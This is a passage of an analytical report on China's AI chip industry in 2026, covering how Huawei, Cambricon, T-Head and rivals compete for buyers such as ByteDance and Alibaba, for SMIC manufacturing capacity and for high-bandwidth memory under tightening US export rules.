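Several rivals, including Hygon and Moore Threads, try to avoid the work of switching from Nvidia by imitating CUDA, and Kunlunxin has software that translates CUDA code for its own chips. This compatibility mainly helps programs start running sooner. It helps less with speed, because engineers tune fast operators to the memory and arithmetic units of one chip, and a translated operator is still tuned for Nvidia's. Huawei has also made its latest chip more compatible with Nvidia's software, which was a main reason for new interest in the chip, according to Capacity's *Huawei AI chip gains orders from ByteDance and Alibaba* (2026).

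Huawei's other advantage is that a leading model developer now does some of the tuning. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released free software components for Ascend, including a compiler, a computing library and a communication library, to match those it had already written for Nvidia, as the Chinese business site 虎嗅 reported in *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026). The 425-teraflop result came two months later and covers one operation in prefill, not a whole model. The brokerage CITIC Securities cites similar utilisation, above 98 per cent, for key parts of both prefill and decode on the 950DT, but notes that performance still trails that of advanced foreign hardware. High utilisation removes the software penalty but cannot raise the chip's peak performance. It also doesn't show whether CANN can now handle a long training run.

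No known independent study from 2025 or 2026 has run the same model on two or more Chinese accelerators. The two papers above tested only Ascend. The developer MiniMax has adapted the M4 model to both the Ascend 950DT and T-Head's M890 supernode, which is the nearest thing to a common test. MiniMax reported that prefill became 4.48 times as fast and decode eight times as fast, but it attributed the gains to changes in the model and did not compare the two chips. Claims that one Chinese chip beats another therefore rest on makers' figures and on what customers do after private trials.

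### What the large buyers order

ByteDance divides its purchases by task. It uses Ascend mainly for training, Cambricon for more demanding inference and chips from Iluvatar CoreX for high-volume inference, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Seeks to Buy More Chinese AI Chips*. There is no public percentage split, but some of the orders have numbers:

- **Huawei:** ByteDance planned to buy more than 40 billion yuan (US$5.6 billion) of Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025, TechNode (2025) reported from unnamed sources.
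- **Cambricon:** ByteDance ordered about 200,000 Siyuan 590s in advance, according to a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin that Tom's Hardware cites. It accounts for more than half of Cambricon's orders.
- **Iluvatar CoreX:** The company expected to deliver at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026, mostly for inference, 凤凰网 reported. ByteDance got them at a favourable price, according to the sources of Liu (2026), in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?*

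ByteDance's planned purchases alone would account for nearly half of the US$12 billion that Huawei expects from AI chips in 2026. So Huawei's lead depends heavily on one customer that is also developing its own chips, and Cambricon depends on ByteDance even more.

ByteDance has also finished pre-training its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026). Pre-training is the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. ByteDance did not name the chipmaker and described the work as preparation for larger runs on next-generation hardware.

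Alibaba has committed to T-Head for training. Wu told analysts on 19 November 2026 that the Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's AI models, was already training its next model on T-Head chips. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that he expected the chips to fully support the very largest training runs by the first quarter of 2027, which implies that they did not yet do so. Alibaba had announced in September that Qwen 4 was in training, but Wu did not say whether he meant that model or how much of the work ran on T-Head hardware. He expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027. For inference, Alibaba will buy more types of chip, including some from other Chinese makers. Huawei and Cambricon can therefore still sell to Alibaba, though mostly for inference, where a chip's weaknesses matter least.

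Model developers without their own chips support a wider range of chips. TrendForce reports that Cambricon's accelerators run the GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models. Such support usually means that a finished model works on the chip, so it is evidence about inference. DeepSeek has reportedly gone further with Huawei and ordered 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, costing US$2.56 billion, for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) relays that figure from a Taiwanese report. The order is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so much of it would have to arrive later.

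For the most demanding training, buyers have still preferred Nvidia. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, lists five models trained on Chinese chips but describes the labs as experimenting with earlier phases of training. Tencent agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced chips in South-East Asia from the American company Oracle in a five-year deal worth about US$7 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited by 虎嗅. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted such remote access. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance then began moving parts of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The new orders will be partly for training, and the companies are placing them more because they lack alternatives than because the Chinese chips passed any test.

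### Official lists and other buyers

Huawei and Cambricon were the only companies on the Chinese government's list of approved AI hardware suppliers in spring 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Hygon, Kunlunxin, T-Head, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX and Nvidia were not on it. The list gives Huawei and Cambricon an advantage with public bodies, but it has not kept the others out of the market. T-Head, which was not on the list, shipped more than twice as many cards as Cambricon in 2025.

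State-owned telecom companies place some of the largest public orders, and they now ask for supernodes. In November 2026 China Mobile opened a tender for 52,160 cards in supernodes, about 2.5 times its first batch. China Telecom sought 5,248 AI servers with supporting equipment for up to 25.8 billion yuan, 第一财经 reports. Such tenders exclude designers that sell only single cards and favor Huawei, which started early with large systems.

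Ordinary companies are further behind in adopting Chinese chips. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 executives in software, finance, manufacturing and retail, respondents planned to spend 46 per cent of their accelerator budgets on Chinese products over the following year, up from 30 per cent. Gao (2026) reports in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* that many were evaluating Hygon and Cambricon. The sample is small and the companies may not buy what they plan to, but the answers suggest that Hygon has a better chance with these companies than its sales to the internet giants indicate.

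### Whether Huawei's cloud business puts customers off

Some of the internet companies' behaviour fits the argument that they avoid Huawei because it competes with them in cloud computing. Huawei struggled to sell earlier Ascend chips to private customers, and ByteDance bought almost none in 2025. Alibaba favours T-Head, and Tencent may order more from Enflame, a chip designer it backs.

The 2026 orders are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the argument that rivalry decides purchases. Huawei was Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier that year, and one of AsiaOne's sources expected it to remain so in 2027. Tencent also buys from Kunlunxin, whose parent Baidu is another cloud competitor. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's revenue forecast included orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. If rivalry decided purchases, ByteDance should have spent most of its money on chips from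 Cambricon, which has no cloud business. But ByteDance's planned spending on Ascend is more than three times Cambricon's annual revenue from all customers, based on the about 6 billion yuan Cambricon earned in the first half of 2026.

Huawei already competed in cloud services before 2026, so that rivalry cannot explain why ByteDance went from almost nothing to 40 billion yuan. TechNode attributes the change to the loss of Nvidia's H20 and to fast-growing use of ByteDance's AI services, and Capacity's sources add that the new Ascend did well in customers' tests. Rivalry probably does affect how much the internet companies invest in alternatives, but they would also do so to lower costs and gain a second source. While every supplier is short of chips, buyers can hardly turn Huawei down, so their preferences will become clear only when they can get enough chips elsewhere.

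## The contest for manufacturing capacity and memory

Customers want more Chinese accelerators than the designers can deliver, so each designer's sales depend heavily on how many processor dies and how much memory it can get. SMIC makes most of the advanced dies produced in China, and the US has restricted sales of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the country since December 2024.

### Why so many designers depend on SMIC

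The leading foreign foundries print their finest patterns with machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC uses older machines that use light of a longer wavelength and prints the finest layers in several passes. Every pass takes machine time and adds another chance of a defect. SMIC's N+2 process, which belongs to the 7-nanometre (7 nm) generation, and its denser successor N+3 both use this method.

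In December 2025 TrendForce judged that SMIC's N+2 had the best stability and yield of any advanced process in China, and put the yield of N+3 at around 20 per cent. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still called SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry in August 2026. In July, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) had described that capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design.

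Some designers have used foreign foundries. TSMC made Cambricon's Siyuan 290, though SMIC makes its successor, the 590. Several Chinese AI chipmakers were still using TSMC or Samsung when the US tightened its rules in November 2026, according to the Chinese magazine Caixin. Huawei had lost access in 2020 but still obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in breach of export controls, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the wafers through an intermediary. These dies supplied much of Ascend production in 2024 and 2025, so Huawei's sales in those years are a poor measure of what SMIC could make for it.

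SMIC does not publish the capacity of its advanced lines. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast capacity for processes of 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the first figure conservative. Their forecast implies growth of a third in 2026, but SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity that year, according to Financial Times sources cited in TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%* (2025). In December 2025, TrendForce saw little room for expansion because SMIC could not freely import equipment and spare parts.

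### How many chips a wafer yields

Wafer capacity is more informative when converted into chips. After allowing for partial dies lost at the edge, a 300 mm wafer holds about 80 Ascend 910C dies, at Epoch AI's figure of 665 mm² each, or about 143 of the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies. Both chips use two dies.

Larger dies also fail more often. If defects occur at random, the fraction of dies without one is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. SMIC's yield on Ascend dies is not public, so the table uses two assumed yields for the large die and shows the yield each would imply for the small die at the same defect density.

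| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield, fewer defects | 50% (assumed) | 66% |
| Chips per wafer | 20 | 47 |
| Yield, more defects | 20% (assumed) | 38% |
| Chips per wafer | 8 | 27 |

The smaller die more than doubles the number of chips per wafer in the better case and more than triples it in the worse one. Each 950 does only about two-thirds as much arithmetic as a 910C, so computing power per wafer rises by about 50 per cent in the better case, which is still a good reason for Huawei to have shrunk the die.

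The worse case may be closer to the truth. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 per cent of Huawei's small phone dies work. At the same defect density, about 18 per cent of 910C dies and 35 per cent of 950 dies would work. The calculation excludes partly defective dies that Huawei can sell with some circuits switched off, so the saleable share should be higher.

The comparison also assumes that both chips' production lines have the same defect density. Epoch AI places the 950 on N+3, and TrendForce estimated that process's yield at 20 per cent. If that yield applied to the 950's die, a wafer would produce 14 chips, fewer than the 20 that a 910C wafer produces at a 50 per cent yield. Huawei therefore benefits from the smaller die only if SMIC has improved N+3's yield since December 2025.

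### Cambricon's plan for 500,000 chips

Cambricon planned to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output. Up to 300,000 of them would be the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* takes these figures from Bloomberg, which also reported a yield of about 20 per cent for Cambricon's largest dies.

Halfway through the year, Cambricon was far behind the target. IDC counted at most 100,000 of its cards shipped in the first six months, which left at least 400,000 for the second half. Shipments could rise in that half, since TrendForce had warned that mass production of the 690 might not begin until then, but they were unlikely to quadruple. Weak demand probably does not explain the shortfall, since ByteDance alone had ordered about 200,000 Siyuan 590s.

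Cambricon needed only a small share of the wafer capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC. If Cambricon's large die is about the size of a 910C die and each chip uses one, a wafer gives 16 chips at a 20 per cent yield. All 300,000 flagship chips would then need about 1,600 wafers a month, less than 3 per cent of the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have. So either SMIC's advanced capacity is much smaller than forecast, or other customers have claimed most of it, or Cambricon lacked something else, such as memory.

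### Who gets SMIC's wafers

SMIC does not publish how it divides its advanced wafers among customers, so the evidence for Huawei's priority is indirect. A supply-chain source told 经济观察报 in November 2026 that, on current production schedules, Ascend would still dominate deliveries of Chinese accelerators in 2027, with T-Head second and the other designers sharing the rest.

Huawei has several advantages in getting wafers. It is a large and steady customer because it orders phone processors as well as accelerators. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's engineers to work directly with SMIC's to raise yields and develop the next process, and they note that the Chinese state tends to concentrate resources on a few national champions. But Huawei's phone processors also use wafers that could go to Ascend. Their small dies yield better, and in 2025 SMIC gave Ascend only a small part of its total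 capacity.

Chip factories built for Huawei could ease the competition. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that one would start making AI chips by the end of that year and two more in 2026. At full production, the three could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time and free SMIC capacity for Cambricon, MetaX and Biren. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and runs these factories. They also estimate that it spent US$7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

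There is little sign that the new fabs had relieved the shortage by late 2026. James's description of SMIC in August implies that it had no sizeable rival in making 7 nm chips. Lin Meibing, an analyst quoted by 经济观察报, said in November that foundries had assigned nearly all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027 and that substantial new capacity would arrive only in the second half. It would be surprising for capacity to be assigned so far ahead if the Huawei fabs were already running at scale.

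A 7 nm line at Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, would give designers another domestic source, but there is no evidence that Hua Hong was selling 7 nm chips by late 2026. The company specialises in power-management chips, microcontrollers and flash memory. Its new Fab 9B in Wuxi is also for speciality processes, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). Hua Hong's lines ran at 102.9 per cent of rated capacity in the third quarter, and its chairman, Bai Peng, said the company could not fill at least half of its orders.

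SMIC's overall utilisation rose from 93.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 97.3 per cent in the third. SMIC normally keeps about 5 per cent of capacity free for engineering and research, but it slowed that work to fill urgent orders. The rise is limited evidence about accelerators, because the 60,000 advanced wafers that SemiAnalysis forecast would be only about 12 per cent of SMIC's total capacity by wafer area. Much of the extra demand was also for the power-management chips and controllers that surround an accelerator in a server.

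New production lines will take time. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said suppliers needed 16 to 24 months to deliver sought-after equipment, and longer for the scarcest machines. SMIC is also raising its prices, which Huawei and the internet companies can absorb more easily than chip designers that are still losing money.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. The bureau's summary of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the new controls also give the government oversight of companies that use advanced foundries in third countries.

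The foundry part amends the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under that earlier rule, a foundry had to presume that a logic chip made at 16 nm or below was a controlled data-centre chip unless someone showed otherwise. 经济观察报 describes three ways in which a Chinese designer could do so:

- The designer could ask the bureau to classify the chip in advance.
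- The foundry could verify that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company could verify the same thing.

The new rule removed both transistor checks for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in mainland China, Macau or five other countries. These companies now need an advance classification or a licence for each case. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the options now depend on where the designer or its parent is based.

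The transistor checks had never helped the largest accelerators. At the density Epoch AI gives for N+3, 30 billion transistors fill about 265 mm², while the two dies of an Ascend 950 cover 800 mm². A chip made on a comparable foreign process would have to be far smaller than an Ascend to qualify. The AI chip designers therefore probably lost more capacity for modest inference chips than for their most powerful ones.

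TSMC reportedly paused shipments to affected Chinese designers (Morales, 2026). Samsung told some Chinese customers that it would hold back certain processors while it applied for licences. Shipments of chips that already had a US classification could continue, and several makers of phone and camera chips told investors that theirs did.

Investors at first expected tighter controls to help Chinese chipmakers. In the week of Huang's resignation, before the rule appeared, Cambricon's shares were on course to gain about 22 per cent and Hygon's 7 per cent, according to China Money Network's *China AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Upheaval Revives US Chip Fears* (2026). The foundry restrictions then drove down shares in the smaller designers. On 19 November Enflame fell 20 per cent, MetaX 15 per cent and Moore Threads 8 per cent. Six days later Biren fell 25 per cent and Iluvatar CoreX 19 per cent.

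The companies replied that their operations were normal. Biren said it had replaced the relevant foreign components and services with domestic or in-house ones, and Iluvatar CoreX cited partnerships with several Chinese suppliers, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Enflame said it was working with Chinese partners to develop chips for a domestic supply chain, which suggests some of those chips were not yet in volume production. None of the companies said in their replies how many wafers they had secured.

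Share prices are only a rough guide to which companies are exposed. MetaX's shares fell sharply even though the supply-chain source quoted by 经济观察报 thought the company had nearly completed a domestic manufacturing route for its C600 and that the chip faced little risk of interruption. Yicai Global reported in *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) that by 1 December shares in the AI chip supply chain, including those of Ascend suppliers, had risen on hopes of more domestic demand.

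The rule favours companies that already have production slots at SMIC, such as Huawei, which had mostly completed its move there. A designer moving from TSMC or Samsung often needs months for new masks, a trial batch and customer tests, and would then wait for capacity that SMIC has largely promised to others.

Even so, Huawei could end up with less of SMIC's advanced capacity for its AI chips. Phone designers such as Xiaomi and Oppo have used TSMC, which left more of that capacity for AI chips. If the bureau is slow to classify their new processors, some of their orders may move to SMIC. Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei was using shell companies to have its network switch chips and server processors made at TSMC. If tighter checks stop that, Huawei will need SMIC wafers for those chips too.

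### Whether memory is the tighter limit

Lin considers HBM, more than advanced wafers, the main bottleneck for Chinese accelerators. SemiAnalysis had reached the same view in 2025, citing trade talks in which Beijing asked Washington to relax controls on HBM but not on lithography equipment or TSMC.

Epoch AI's model of Huawei's production starts from memory. It takes SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devotes to HBM, allows for defective output and adds a five-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. It then assigns Huawei a share and divides that by the memory each Ascend needs. A smaller Chinese supplier, XMC, adds a tenth of CXMT's output. Epoch AI estimates foreign stockpiles, smuggled HBM and other kinds of memory separately. Its median estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026 breaks down as follows:

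| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Their combined computing power equals that of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 production, which Epoch AI estimates at the equivalent of 23 million H100s. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for this share is 6 per cent. The smuggling figures are the least reliable, because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls them speculative.

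Half of the chips use no HBM, so the shortage affects which kind of Ascend Huawei can sell more than how many. Patel and colleagues missed this in 2025. They predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, but IDC counted 572,000 Huawei cards in the first half of that year alone. They also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed the 950PR around such memory and sold the chip for prefill.

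Epoch AI's model assumes that memory sets the limit and does not test whether wafers are scarcer. Epoch AI notes that its figures for domestic output would be upper bounds if processor dies or packaging ran short first. By a rough calculation, Huawei would need about 3,700 wafers a month to make 1.5 million Ascends, at 20 chips a wafer for the 910C and 47 for the 950. Even at a 20 per cent yield for both dies, it would need about 10,700, or 18 per cent of SemiAnalysis's forecast for SMIC in 2026. Leftover TSMC dies would reduce the number of wafers needed.

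For Huawei, memory looks like the tighter limit, unless SMIC's real capacity is a small fraction of the forecast or phone chips take nearly all of it. A smaller designer can still run out of wafers first. If SMIC serves Huawei and other large customers first, the smaller designer's supply depends more on its priority with SMIC than on total capacity. This may be why TrendForce, writing about Cambricon, stressed SMIC, while SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI, writing about Huawei, stressed HBM.

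### How much memory the rivals can get

The memory shortage probably affects Huawei's rivals at least as severely as Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all of XMC's, enough for 240,000 chips with 96 GB each. The remaining quarter of CXMT's HBM would supply only about 70,000 rival chips with the same amount of memory. T-Head, whose Zhenwu 810E also has 96 GB, shipped 133,000 cards in the first half of the year.

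The rivals must therefore have used other memory, unless Epoch AI's split is wrong. One source is the stockpile of about 13 million HBM stacks Chinese companies built up before the US controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes a fifth went to companies other than Huawei, which would be enough memory for about 430,000 chips with 96 GB each, before packaging losses. The whole stockpile will probably run out in 2026. Rivals can also put cheaper memory in inference cards, as Huawei did with the 950PR, but Huawei had the volume to justify a custom design.

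Epoch AI's shares are assumptions rather than delivery records. Epoch AI assigns Huawei 80 per cent of smuggled HBM because that matches Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing output. This is a reasonable guess, but because it is based on Huawei's lead in output, it cannot be used as evidence that better access to memory explains that lead.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) will not get easier to buy abroad. Lin said that Nvidia and foreign cloud companies had reserved nearly all of the 2027 output of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM, and that supplies of the older HBM3 would shrink. Chinese designers will depend more on CXMT, whose HBM production Epoch AI expects to grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's share of that production to fall from 75 per cent to 65 per cent as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba compete for supply.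 On those assumptions, Huawei's supply would grow from 22,500 wafers a month to 65,000, and its rivals' supply from 7,500 to 35,000.
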